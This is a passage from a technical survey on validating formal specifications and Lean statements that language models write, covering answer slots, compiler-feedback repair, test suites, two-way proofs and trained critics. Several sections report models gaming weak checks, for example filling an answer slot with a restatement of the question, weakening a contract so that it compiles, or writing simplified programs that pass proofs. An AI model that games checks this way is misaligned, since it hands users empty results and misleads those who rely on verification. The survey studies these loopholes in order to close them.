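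A parser would have been easy to provide, since the formulas were Python expressions built from a handful of functions. A parser always gives the same result for the same text, and it cannot alter a formula. A model may miss an error, change a formula that was already valid, or alter a formula's meaning while fixing its syntax. However, a model can suggest a repair, which a parser usually cannot. It therefore makes sense to check each formula with the parser, ask a model for a repair only if the check fails, and run the parser again on the repaired version.

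VernaCopter also sent a formula back to the syntax checker when the optimizer could not find a path. But a formula can be well formed and still have no solution. If the key is too far away to reach in 30 seconds, changing the limit to 40 will produce a path, but not the one the user asked for. However, van de Laar and colleagues report that the system sometimes writes constraints stricter than the task requires, in which case relaxing them is right. A critic has to compare the formula with the original command to tell these cases apart.

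### Answers that restate the question

In mathematics, a statement can also pass all the usual checks while its answer is useless. A Lean theorem is a statement to prove, whereas many problems are questions that begin with "find" or "determine". Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Sage*, describe three ways to turn such a question into a theorem. For the task of finding an integer x with x + 5 = 0, they are:

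| Encoding | Lean statement | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Answer included | `theorem target : (-5 : Int) + 5 = 0` | someone must already know the answer |
| Separate answer slot | `def answer : Int := sorry` and `theorem target : answer + 5 = 0` | the prover must edit a definition as well as write a proof |
| Existence | `theorem target : ∃ x : Int, x + 5 = 0` | a proof may not reveal the answer |

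If the generator has to include the answer, it may guess. Hirtz and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B 300 competition problems without their solutions. When the model wrote each statement in one call, 73% of the statements contained an answer. About 46% of the answers that the researchers compared with the official solutions were false. A theorem with a false answer type-checks, but nobody can prove it. Telling the model not to solve the problem reduced the share of statements containing an answer only to 63%. Splitting the translation into four stages, with instructions to rewrite each question as a claim that a solution exists, reduced it to 1%.

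The existence encoding has a different weakness, which is clearest for yes-or-no questions. A generator that cannot determine the answer might write "P or not P", which can be proved in one step in Lean's logic for any P.

The answer slot separates finding an answer from proving it. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Discover and Prove*, call this "Hard Mode", because the prover must replace two `sorry` placeholders, one for the answer and one for the proof. The slot can also make a formal statement more faithful to the original problem. For example, a 1962 International Mathematical Olympiad problem asks for all real numbers that satisfy an inequality. The version in a widely used benchmark required only a proof that every solution lies in a certain range. The two-slot version treats the answer as a set, so the prover must also show that every number in the set is a solution.

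However, the slot for a set accepts more than a useful answer. The question "For which real numbers x is x² − 4 = 0?" becomes:

```
def answer : Set ℝ := sorry
theorem target : ∀ x : ℝ, x ∈ answer ↔ x^2 - 4 = 0 := sorry
```

The expected answer for the equation x² − 4 = 0 is {2, −2}, but a model can instead fill the slot with `{x | x^2 - 4 = 0}`, the set of all x for which x² − 4 = 0. The theorem then states that x² − 4 = 0 if and only if x² − 4 = 0, which is true and takes one step to prove. The answer parses, has the required type and contradicts nothing, and the proof is valid, but the model hasn't solved the equation.

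Liu and colleagues often saw proofs of this kind when they gave a prover both slots, and had to exclude them by hand. In their own system, one model solves the problem in ordinary language and fills in the answer slot. A different model, the prover, receives only the resulting theorem, so it cannot choose a convenient answer. This system proved 201 of the 244 problems in one benchmark, compared with 57 when the prover had to fill both slots. The separation does not fully close the loophole, because the first model could still restate the question as its answer. It is instructed to copy the final answer from a worked solution, but no symbolic program enforces this.

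### Why a closed form is hard to define

Mathematicians would rule out an answer that just restates the question by asking for a "closed form", an explicit expression for the answer. To enforce this, a checker has to examine how the answer is written, because `{x | x^2 - 4 = 0}` and `{2, -2}` are the same set and share every mathematical property. Comparing the submission with a known answer does not help if the comparison accepts any proof that the two are equal, since Lean can prove that these sets are equal.

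Simple rules about notation exclude legitimate answers. A ban on the notation `{x | ...}` would stop the trick, but it would also exclude the answer "all x below −4/3 or above 0", which *Beyond Theorem Proving* (2025) writes this way in an example. A ban on describing a number by its defining property would have the same problem. If the question asks for the positive number whose square is 2, the answer is √2, which is defined by that same property.

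Hirtz and colleagues propose a stricter type instead. If the answer must be a list, then `{x | x^2 - 4 = 0}` has the wrong type, while the list [2, −2] has the right one. As they point out, this only works for questions with finitely many solutions. Even then, a prover can give a list without finding the solutions. It only has to prove that the solution set is finite, because Lean's mathematical library can then convert the set to a list by using the axiom of choice. Banning that axiom would prevent this, but much ordinary mathematics in Lean depends on it.

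The same problem arises when the answer is a number. If a question asks for the smallest natural number with some property, the expression "the smallest natural number with this property" has the right type, and the prover then only has to show that such a number exists.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, uses a separate answer slot and fixes its type in advance, so that a solver cannot change the question by choosing the type. For example, the value of 1/2 × 2 is 1 with rational numbers, but 0 with natural numbers, because Lean then rounds 1/2 down to 0. If the type were left open, a solver could supply either answer. Declaring the slot rational leaves only 1. According to *Formal Conjectures*, Lean cannot check whether an answer is mathematically meaningful, so mathematicians or capable AI systems must judge that.

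For some questions, a symbolic rule is enough. If the answer must be a specific integer, a checker can accept only digits with an optional minus sign. Answers that are functions, infinite sets or expressions with parameters are harder to check, so a critic or a person has to decide whether the answer does more than restate the question.

Many other errors in the collection have passed a type check. Its maintainers have corrected 291 unfaithful statements. In 140 of them, the formalizer had misrepresented the text, for example by leaving out a condition. Another 103 involved a misunderstanding of Lean's types or operators, one of the most common kinds of error in formalization. For example, Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. Nine were syntax slips that still produced a valid expression. In one of these, a misplaced parenthesis made the statement take the limit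 of the claim "f(n)/n is infinite" instead of claiming that the limit of f(n)/n is infinite.

### Repair from compiler messages

When a check fails, most systems send the error back to the generator. *FaithSieve* (2026), a system for evaluating mathematical proofs, gives the model the current Lean statement and the compiler's messages, and prompts it to repair only the Lean code. The messages usually give the location and kind of the error, but they can be misleading. Hirtz and colleagues note that one mistake in an early definition can cause dozens of errors further down.

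A repair can make a specification compile by changing what it means. Suppose a generator writes the Dafny contract for the maximum task but uses `list[i]` instead of `s[i]` in the second postcondition. Dafny reports an unknown name. The model can change `list` to `s`, which gives the correct contract, or delete the line, which leaves the weak specification that accepts the maximum plus 1. Both versions compile, so a loop that stops at the first success would accept either one.

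*Beyond Compilation* (2026) measured how compiler feedback affects translations of English mathematics into Lean:

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Statements that compiled | 54 | 203 |
| Compiled and faithful | 45 | 127 |
| Compiled but unfaithful | 9 | 76 |

Feedback nearly tripled the number of faithful statements, but it also made compilation a weaker sign of faithfulness. Without feedback, 83% of the statements that compiled were faithful, compared with 63% after feedback. These totals do not show how often a repair changed a correct meaning, because some of the 76 may have been unfaithful from the first draft, which a syntax error had kept from compiling.

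Adding a critic to the repair loop can help. In *Sage*, a critic compares each draft with the original problem, and the next prompt includes its objections along with Lean's messages. An independent judge model then decides which of the final statements are faithful. When the generator also had a written solution to the problem, the share of statements that compiled and satisfied the judge rose from 75.0% with compiler messages alone to 77.3% with the critic, a difference of seven problems out of 300. Without a solution, it rose from 42.7% to 50.3%. If the critic in the loop is used as the judge instead, the improvement with solutions is far larger, from 74.7% to 93.7%, but this figure is less informative because the system keeps revising a statement until that critic approves it or the attempts run out.

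Limiting what a repair can change also helps. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) finds the translation step that failed and repairs only that step. In *AuXSpec* (2026), which translates descriptions of programs into specifications, the repairing model receives one broken section and the compiler's messages. The rest of the file is read-only, and the system replaces the broken section with the model's reply. If the fault is in a different section, the model returns the section it was given unchanged and names the other one.

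The prompt in *AuXSpec* also lists two repairs that look technical but weaken the meaning. One adds a bound that the problem does not contain, such as by changing "for every n" to "for every n below 1,000". The other replaces a general condition with a computation that returns true or false. If every repair that compiles would weaken the specification, the model has to leave the section unchanged and report "no-faithful-repair". Like the option to refuse an inexpressible planning goal, this gives the model an alternative to a bad translation. But a program enforces only the restriction on which section can change, and the model itself judges whether its repair within that section preserves the meaning.

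Each repaired version must therefore be compared with the request again, even if an earlier version passed. *FaithSieve* alternates between compiling a statement and checking its meaning, and begins the proof only after the statement has passed both checks. It then leaves the statement unchanged unless it confirms a fault in it, in which case it returns to the earlier stage. If the prover runs out of time or cannot fix the compilation errors, the result is "inconclusive".

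## Testing whether a specification says enough

A specification that parses, type-checks and contains no contradictions can still be weak, like candidates (a) to (c) for the maximum task. Examples can expose the weakness even without a correct specification to compare against. A positive test pairs an input with a correct output, which the specification should accept, and a negative test pairs an input with a wrong output, which the specification should reject.

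### Correct and wrong outputs

The maximum of [5, 3, 7] is 7. Two wrong outputs, 5 and 9, are enough to distinguish the four candidates. The table adds two more specifications. Specification (e) is too strict because it requires the maximum to come first, and (f) has the right postcondition but a precondition that no list can meet.

| Specification | Input [5, 3, 7] | Output 7 (correct) | Output 5 (wrong) | Output 9 (wrong) |
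|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) true | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| (b) the result is at least every element | accepts | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| (c) the result is an element | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| (d) both (b) and (c) | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| (e) as (d), and the result is the first element | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| (f) as (d), but the list must have fewer than 0 elements | rejects | accepts | accepts | accepts |

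Only (d) gets every verdict right. (b) wrongly accepts the output 9, and (c) wrongly accepts 5. If only correct outputs were tested, (a), (b) and (c) would all pass too. *Spec-Harness* (2026) notes that a postcondition of "true" gets a perfect score on correct outputs, so the paper also tests each specification on up to five altered versions of every correct output.

A specification whose precondition can never be met allows any behaviour, so (f) accepts all three outputs and its fault shows only in the first column. Preconditions therefore need their own tests, including some with invalid inputs. If the precondition of (d) did not exclude the empty list, no program could meet the specification, because an empty list has no element to return. A full set of tests therefore covers valid inputs, invalid inputs, correct outputs and wrong outputs.

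The wrong outputs have to be chosen with care. For VERINA, Ye and colleagues made at least three negative tests from each positive one, except where the output is true or false and only one wrong output exists. In the task of removing the element at position k, the positive test removes position 2 (counting from 0) from [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and gets [1, 2, 4, 5]. These are its negative tests:

| Negative test | What is wrong |
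|---|---|
| k = 5 | the list has no position 5 |
| output [1, 2, 4] | the result is too short |
| output [2, 2, 4, 5] | an element before position k has changed |
| output [1, 2, 4, 4] | an element after position k is wrong |

Each of the three wrong outputs violates a different part of the postcondition, so a specification that lacks any one part will fail a test. Another method is to put bugs into a correct program and record what it returns, which gives errors that a programmer might make. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) counts a set of postconditions as complete only if the set passes every test on the original program and rejects every buggy version.

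One input is rarely enough, however well chosen the wrong outputs are. On [5, 3, 7], the postcondition "the result is the last element" gets the same verdicts as (d) because the maximum is last. A second list, such as [3, 7, 5], distinguishes the two.

### Getting a verdict from a formula

For a given list and output, a short loop can decide whether (b) holds. Other specifications are harder to evaluate because they refer to infinitely many values. Suppose the task is to find the integer square root of x, the largest integer r whose square is at most x. A natural postcondition is that r² ≤ x and every integer m with m² ≤ x is at most r. No program can try every m, so someone has to prove the second part or rewrite the postcondition in a form that a program can compute, such as r ≥ 0 and r² ≤ x < (r + 1)².

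VERINA has reference specifications, so its evaluator first has a model try to prove that the generated specification and the reference imply each other. If the proof attempt fails, the evaluator checks the implications on the test values, using random values for any remaining variables. The verdict is "holds" if there is a proof, "does not hold" if there is a counterexample, and "might hold" if the tests pass without a proof. A few cases remain "unknown".

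*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,006 programming-contest problems, each with a Verus specification, a Rust program and a proof. A tool called Post2Exe translates a Verus postcondition into ordinary Rust code, which then runs on the tests. To produce wrong outputs for the negative tests, a language model wrote five subtly faulty versions of each program, another tool made small changes to the code, and a script altered correct outputs directly. The median problem has about 270 positive tests and 2,610 negative ones.

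Post2Exe found 60 weak postconditions that had passed expert review. One was for the task of finding the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, where the answer is [−1, −1] if the number is absent. The postcondition did not require each position to be either −1 or non-negative, so it accepted [−9, −8]. A reader can easily overlook a case like this because no sensible program would return that answer, but a model in training might if the checker accepted it.

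The tool could translate only 85% of the postconditions. Experts read the other 152 and found 13 more weak ones. The tool failed to translate 18% of the postconditions for hard LeetCode problems, compared with 5% for easy ones, so tests of this kind are least available for hard problems, where they are most likely to be needed.

Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, ran into the same limit. They restated the benchmark's specifications (1,007 in their version) so that they could prove the programs correct in Lean, and then ran the restated specifications on the benchmark's tests. This validated 658 of them. The remainder fell into four groups:

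| Why the tests could not settle it | Specifications |
|---|---|
| The tests did not finish | 169 |
| A quantifier ranged over too many values to try | 134 |
| The problem had no tests | 44 |
| The problem had several correct answers | 2 |

The researchers had an agent review all of the first group but only 20 from each of the next two, and it found no errors. Claude Opus 5.5 then proved all 1,325 theorems for these problems, at a median cost of $1.20 each. In VeriContest's own evaluation, the best model had produced an accepted Verus proof for only 14% of the problems. The quality of the specification now matters more, because a model can cheaply prove almost any true statement about a program of this size, including a weak one.

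*AuXSpec* gives each problem two postconditions, one that describes the correct output in logical terms and one that Lean can run, along with a theorem that the two agree on all valid inputs. For about a third of its 3,037 problems, Lean derives the runnable version from the logical one, so they agree automatically. For the others, a model writes the runnable version, and the proof comes later. Attempts to prove the theorems exposed errors in 31 problems that had passed all the tests and a review by language models. In 19 of these, the error was in the logical version, which the tests never run. Without the proof, a system could test one postcondition and verify its programs against another that isn't equivalent.

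### Verified programs with no postcondition

Before testing a postcondition, it is worth checking that the program has one. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that the usual report, that a verifier accepted some percentage of programs, mixes up three properties. They call these surfaces:

| Surface | Question | Check | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
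| A | Did the verifier accept the program? | run Dafny or Verus | the postcondition may be missing or empty |
| B | Does the program's contract refer to the specification? | the ensures-binding gate | the specification may be too weak |
| C | Does the specification match the request? | tests, such as Post2Exe | a requirement may have no test |

Surface B matters in systems that keep the specification and the program in separate files. Suppose the specification file defines a predicate `MaxCorrect` that states the conditions of (d). The predicate has no effect unless one of the program's postconditions uses it. If the program has no `ensures` line, Dafny still checks that it terminates and never reads outside the list, but the result can be anything, as under (a).

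The ensures-binding gate looks for the missing reference. Let E₁ to Eₙ be the program's `ensures` clauses, Preds(S) the predicates and functions that the specification file S defines, and Ids(Eᵢ) the names that appear in clause Eᵢ. The gate accepts the program if

```
n ≥ 1  ∧  ∃i, ∃p ∈ Preds(S) : p ∈ Ids(Eᵢ)
```

The check requires at least one postcondition that uses a name from the specification file. It takes less than 10 milliseconds because it only reads the program's syntax tree and does not prove anything about the program.

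Vempaty and colleagues applied the gate to a pipeline, published by Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula in 2025, that writes a program in Dafny, verifies it and translates it into Python. They reproduced the pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7 and generated ten programs for each problem in three collections of coding tasks. The last two rows of the table are shares of the accepted programs.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
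|---|---|---|---|
| Programs generated | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| With any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Passed the gate | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

Vempaty and colleagues qualify the gap between 99.1% and 1.9%. The pipeline was never meant to produce postconditions. The example in its prompt has a method without one and puts the expected results into `expect` statements, which Dafny assumes to be true during verification and checks only when the program runs. The model copied this pattern. The problem is therefore the use of the acceptance rate to measure correctness, not the pipeline.

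The gate can also reject a meaningful contract. It would reject the Dafny method `Max`, which states candidate (d) directly in two `ensures` lines, because neither line uses a name from a separate file. Yet it would accept a program whose postcondition refers to a predicate defined as "true". The gate shows whether a system follows its own convention, which is useful within a system that has one. The row above it is more informative for comparing systems. Almost 95% of the accepted HumanEval programs had no postcondition in any file.

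For surface C, Vempaty and colleagues used their own pipeline, VCG, which translates verified Dafny into Rust and applies the gate to every component. They then ran hidden tests on the programs whose components had all passed:

| | Fully verified programs | Failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust | 1,080 | 124 (11.48%) |
| LeetCode problems from VeriContest | 1,545 | 229 (14.82%) |

A weak specification would explain such a failure, because the gate does not check what a predicate such as `MaxCorrect` requires. But the failure could also come from the translation to Rust, the code that runs the tests, or an error in the expected outputs. Vempaty and colleagues did not trace the individual failures, and they describe the figures only as a proxy for faithfulness.

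Hidden tests can also miss a weak specification, because a correct program may meet it. The other 1,316 verified programs from VeriContest passed their hidden tests, and Vempaty and colleagues ran the benchmark's full evaluation on them. This evaluation compares the precondition with the reference and tests the postcondition with Post2Exe. Only 535 programs (41%) passed. Since all of them had already been verified and tested, most of the 781 rejections were presumably due to specifications that were too weak or too strict.

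### A set of tests for each requirement

A failed test shows that a specification is wrong, but not which part to change. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, built a system, VeriSpecGen, that keeps track of the requirement behind each test. It works in six steps:

1. A model splits the request into atomic requirements, each a single property that an example can test. For "find the most frequent element of a list", these are that the list is not empty, that no element occurs more often than the result, and a rule for ties.
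2. For each requirement the model proposes valid and invalid inputs. A reference program computes the correct outputs, and the model alters them to get wrong ones. The system records which requirement each test belongs to.
3. The model writes a Lean specification from the requirements, as far as possible with one clause for each.
4. Lean tries to prove or disprove each test. If it can do neither, a language model decides that test.
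5. The system looks up the requirements behind the failed tests, and the model repairs the clauses for those requirements.
6. When every test passes, the model looks for new tests that break the specification. If it finds one, the system adds the test and returns to the repair step.

In the fourth step, each test becomes a short formula. Here x is the input, y a correct output and y′ a wrong one:

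| Test | Formula that must hold |
|---|---|
| Correct output | pre(x) ∧ post(x, y) |
| Invalid input | ¬pre(x) |
| Wrong output | pre(x) ∧ ¬post(x, y′) |

The first and third formulas require the precondition to hold, so the impossible precondition of (f) fails both.

In the list [1, 2], for example, both elements occur once, so only the rule for ties determines the answer. A specification without that rule accepts both 1 and 2. The test that checks whether the wrong answer is rejected therefore fails, and its record traces the failure to the third requirement. The model then adds the missing clause and doesn't need to change the clause about frequency.

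On VERINA's tasks, VeriSpecGen raised the share of correct specifications from 59.0% to 86.6% with Claude Opus 4.5, and from 50.7% to 72.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ye and colleagues also tested reduced versions, all with up to 25 rounds of repair:

| Method | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no repair | 59.0% | 29.3% |
| Repair based on the model's own judgement | 72.2% | 27.0% |
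| Repair based on tests, without separate requirements | 73.8% | 20.9% |
| VeriSpecGen without the search for new tests | 81.0% | 48.9% |
| VeriSpecGen | 86.6% | 50.3% |

The weaker model did worse with tests alone than with no repair. Ye and colleagues suggest that a failed test confuses such a model unless the model is also told which requirement the test concerns. The third method lacked both the list of requirements and the tracing, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

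VeriSpecGen depends on its first two steps. If the model overlooks the rule for ties, no test will cover it, and the search for new tests may not help because it starts from the same list of requirements. In these experiments, a language model also wrote the reference program. If that program breaks ties in the wrong way, the expected outputs will be wrong, and the system will change a faithful specification to match them. The 86.6% score already reflects such errors because it was measured with VERINA's own tests, which VeriSpecGen never saw.

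Scores on VERINA have risen quickly. In 2025 the best model, OpenAI's o3, wrote a correct specification for 52.3% of the tasks. In November 2026, a 27-billion-parameter model from *AuXSpec*, trained with tests of this kind as its reward, reached 84.5% on the first attempt. It reached 90.5% with four attempts per task, though a user would still have to find out which attempt was right. The median VERINA task has only 5 positive and 12 negative tests, so a specification that passes them without a proof may still be wrong.

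### Tests that people wrote to break programs

Wrong outputs generated by a model or script may miss the mistakes that matter. The programming-contest site Codeforces is a better source of wrong outputs. After a program passes the official tests, other contestants can submit a "hack", an input on which they expect it to fail. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, used these hacks to build a benchmark of 581 tasks in which an agent writes a Verus precondition and postcondition for a contest problem.

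A hack can supply any of the four kinds of test. The precondition must accept the hack's input if the site judged it valid and reject it otherwise. When the input is valid, the postcondition should accept the program's output only if the site judged it correct. The official tests add further valid inputs and correct outputs. On average, a task has 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid inputs, 78 correct outputs and 55 wrong ones.

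For each test, the grader first has Verus try to prove that the specification accepts or rejects the example. If Verus can prove neither, the grader compiles the specification into Rust and runs it. A specification counts as correct only if it passes every test. The agent can use Verus and see three sample tests while it works, but all three show only what the specification should accept, so the agent has to work out for itself what the specification should exclude.

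Each agent had a budget of $2.50 and 75 minutes per task. The models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones would probably score higher.

| Model | Accepted everything it should | Also rejected everything it should |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

The difference between the columns is the share of specifications that passed all the positive tests but failed a negative one. For GPT-5.3-Codex, these were about a quarter of the specifications that passed all the positive tests. Three models with downloadable weights scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, partly because many of their specifications did not compile.

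Some specifications were too permissive and others too strict. One accepted pairs of numbers with a common factor, although the task required pairs without one. Another described a union of intervals in such a complicated way that it rejected correct answers. In other cases, the precondition omitted something the problem guarantees about its input, so a prover might be unable to verify a correct program.

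Most of these failures do not seem to come from misunderstanding the problem. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems that had only one correct output for each input and for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification. The model wrote a correct Python program for 153 of them. Xie and colleagues found a similar gap on VeriContest, where GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems but a correct specification for only 57.2%. A specification has to exclude every wrong answer, which takes more than knowing how to compute a right one.

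Even tests from real contests cover only some of the ways a specification can be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate their method with the task of finding the first position of a number in a sorted list. In [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], the first 20 is at position 1, counting from 0. A specification that omits the word "first" also accepts position 3, but it would pass every test if no test list contained a repeated number. Agarwal and colleagues found that adding tests exposes more errors, but with diminishing returns, because new tests increasingly repeat failures that earlier ones had already found. This levelling-off shows that the available tests would expose few further errors, but it would also occur if some requirement were never tested.

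### Proving that code and specification match

A proof can cover every input, including those that nobody thought to test. Zeng, Che and colleagues (2025), in *VeriEquivBench*, supplement ordinary verification with the reverse proof, that the specification allows no output except the program's. For a version of the method `Max` whose only postcondition is (b), the reverse check would look like this in Dafny:

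```
method CheckMax(s: seq<int>)
  requires |s| > 0
{
  var t: int := *;
  assume forall i :: 0 <= i < |s| ==> t >= s[i];
  var r := Max(s);
  assert r == t;
}
```

The first line of the body chooses an arbitrary number t, and the second assumes that t satisfies the postcondition. The last line asserts that t equals the program's result. Dafny cannot prove this, because for [3, 7, 5] the postcondition also allows 8. Since Dafny uses only the contract of `Max`, the script in effect tests whether the contract allows more than one output for the same input. To verify the correct version, Dafny needs the earlier argument that (d) allows only one value.

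If both directions succeed, the code and the specification describe the same function. A failure is harder to interpret. The solver may have missed a proof, but the check also fails for any task with several correct answers. For example, if a user asks for the position of any maximum in [7, 3, 7], both 0 and 2 are correct. A faithful specification has to allow both, but the program returns only one.

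Zeng and colleagues ran the check on three older Dafny collections, and many of the specifications did not pass:

| Collection | Passed in both directions |
|---|---|
| DafnySynthesis | 76.2% |
| CloverBench | 61.3% |
| DafnyBench | 43.1% |

DafnyBench's low figure is unsurprising because the benchmark was not designed to have complete specifications. The DafnySynthesis result is more worrying because other researchers had used its specifications as correct answers. In 50 expert-written examples from DafnySynthesis, earlier reviewers had found five faulty specifications, and the check led Zeng and colleagues to nine more examples with an ambiguous specification or faulty code. One specification omitted the requirement that the length of an array stay the same.

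However, the check does not involve the user's request. A program that returns the first element matches a specification that says "the result is the first element", but both are wrong if the user asked for the maximum. A single positive test, [5, 3, 7] with output 7, would reveal the mistake. Zeng and colleagues saw models exploit this gap when writing both the code and the specification for new, harder problems, with four attempts each. GPT-5 completed the two-way proof most often, but on only 2.65% of the problems, and often with a simplified program that did not do what the user had asked. Zeng and colleagues therefore also compare the specification with the request by having a model translate it back into English, as in Theo's blind comparison.

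*SpecRL* also measures how tightly a specification describes a program, and states that this does not recover an intention that the code lacks. Tests and the two-way proof complement each other, since tests add information about the request and the proof covers inputs that have no tests. This works only if the tests come from a different source than the code and the specification, because a model that writes all three can repeat the same misreading in each.

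Such errors remained in the test set of *AuXSpec* even though every problem had passed the tests and a review by language models. The correct outputs came from existing LeetCode solutions, not from the model that wrote the specifications. Experts then compared 300 of the problems with their descriptions and found errors in 21. The review found nine errors in which the logical and the computable postcondition shared a misunderstanding, so a proof that the two agree could not have revealed it.

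## Using a language model to judge meaning

Many specifications cannot be tested with examples. A theorem about all groups or all continuous functions cannot be run on inputs, and even for programs, Post2Exe could not translate 15% of VeriContest's postconditions into executable code. In these cases, someone has to read the formal statement and decide whether it means the same thing as the request.

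Judging meaning can be hard even when the translation looks literal. According to one textbook statement used in *Beyond Compilation*, a non-empty set of real n × n matrices that is closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. A model translated it into Lean almost word for word. But Mathlib gives every matrix an inverse, using the zero matrix when there is none in ordinary mathematics. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies the Lean conditions without containing the identity, so the Lean statement is false. Two judge models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the translation 6 and 10 out of 10, and three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

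### Training a critic on labelled errors

Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *CriticLean*, trained models specifically for this comparison. They started with 4,000 pairs of a mathematical problem and a Lean statement, half of them correct and half wrong. Human experts had explained what was right or wrong with each, and Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded their comments into step-by-step reasoning. These are some of the kinds of error they distinguish:

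| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Premise | leaves out the condition that a variable is positive |
| Representation | writes "the determinant is 1" for "all eigenvalues are 1" |
| Goal | proves that a value exists when the problem asks for the value |
| Concept | writes pointwise convergence for locally uniform convergence |
| Added assumption | fixes a number that the problem leaves open |
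| Operators | reads tan²(π/9) as ((tan π)/9)² |
| Incomplete translation | drops "or disprove" from "prove or disprove" |

The second error makes the statement cover too many matrices. For example, a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1/2 has determinant 1, but neither of its eigenvalues is 1. Type and syntax errors were the most common faults among the wrong pairs, but a compiler already finds most of those.

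To get more examples of subtle errors, Peng and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro corrupt correct statements. For each statement, the model chose two suitable faults from a checklist and rewrote the Lean code to contain them. They prompted it to make mistakes that a person might plausibly make.

They trained some critics to imitate the written explanations and others by reinforcement learning on the 4,000 labelled pairs. The reward has two components, each 0 or 1. Accuracy is 1 if the verdict agrees with the experts' label, and format is 1 if the reply has the required layout. The final reward is the lower of the two:

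```
reward = min(accuracy, format)
```

A critic scores 0 for a wrong verdict in the right layout, whereas averaging the verdict and layout scores would have given it half credit. The reward does not depend on the explanation, so a correct verdict for a bad reason still scores 1.

The researchers tested critics on 500 other pairs, 250 correct and 250 wrong. The last column of the table is the false-accept rate.

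| Critic | Accuracy | Correct pairs accepted | Wrong pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.2% | 95.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.6% | 96.0% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as a critic | 87.0% | 88.4% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0% | 91.6% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, trained as a critic | 72.0% | 60.4% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 95.6% | 60.0% |

Reinforcement learning mainly made the critics stricter. Qwen2.5-32B became slightly less accurate overall, but its false-accept rate fell by almost two thirds. This trade-off is often worthwhile in a system that can try again, because the system makes another attempt after rejecting a faithful statement but stops searching after accepting an unfaithful one.

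The false-accept rates are probably somewhat lower than they would be in practical use. Fifty of the wrong pairs do not compile, and the benchmark includes the compiler's messages for them. If the trained Qwen3-32B rejected all 50, its 36 false accepts came from the 200 wrong pairs that compile, a rate of 18%.

### Planted and natural errors

Critics do worse on mistakes that people made unintentionally. In *ReForm*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) had experts check 859 items based on miniF2F (high-school competition problems) and ProofNet, two widely used collections of Lean statements. The experts found errors in 16.4% of miniF2F's human-written statements and 38.5% of ProofNet's. Gemini 2.5 Pro was again the most accurate critic tested, at 85.8%, but the published precision, recall and accuracy imply that it accepted roughly a third of the unfaithful statements, about twice its rate on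 the CriticLean pairs.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference in *FormalRx*. Their 8-billion-parameter critic gives a verdict, chooses one of 28 error types, quotes the faulty code and writes a corrected statement. They trained it mostly on errors that Claude Sonnet 4 had planted in correct statements. The critic missed 16% of new errors planted in the same way, about as many as Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest general model in that test. It missed 35% of the errors in Chen and colleagues' collection, and almost half of its rejections there were wrong. GPT-5-mini missed about as many of those errors but wrongly rejected far fewer correct statements.

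The training helped more with diagnosis. The FormalRx critic scored 0.71 out of 1 at naming the type of a planted error, compared with 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A generator can use such a diagnosis to repair a statement, though Wang and colleagues had no external test of this ability.

General models have also overtaken the CriticLean models on harder mathematics. Patel, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *MathAtlas*, tested critics on 200 translations of definitions and statements from graduate textbooks:

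| Critic | Accuracy on CriticLean's pairs | Graduate definitions | Graduate statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriticLean, 14 billion parameters | 84.4% | 68% | 56% |
| CriticLean, 32 billion parameters | 86.4% | 80% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 with a tuned prompt | 79.0% | 86% | 80% |

The prompt for GPT-5.2 contained examples from the same collection of textbooks, which may explain part of its lead. The smaller CriticLean model did little better than chance on graduate statements, although it had done well on competition problems.

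The method of comparison also affects accuracy. LeanScorer splits a statement into premises and conclusions and judges them one at a time. In *Decompose, Structure, and Repair* (2026), it raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 84.0% to 89.7%, and the share of its acceptances that were right from 86.2% to 95.6%. But a structured comparison apparently does not make up for a weaker model. In *Beyond Compilation*, LeanScorer with an older DeepSeek model agreed with the human majority on only 45 of 59 cases, while a rule that required high grades from both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on 54.

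By October 2026, researchers were using general models such as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.7 Flash as judges. In *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026), the judges could also answer "uncertain" if a diagram or definition was missing or the meaning of an answer slot was unclear. Without this option, a judge has to guess in such cases, and readers can't distinguish those guesses from its other verdicts.

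### Adding a critic to the compiler

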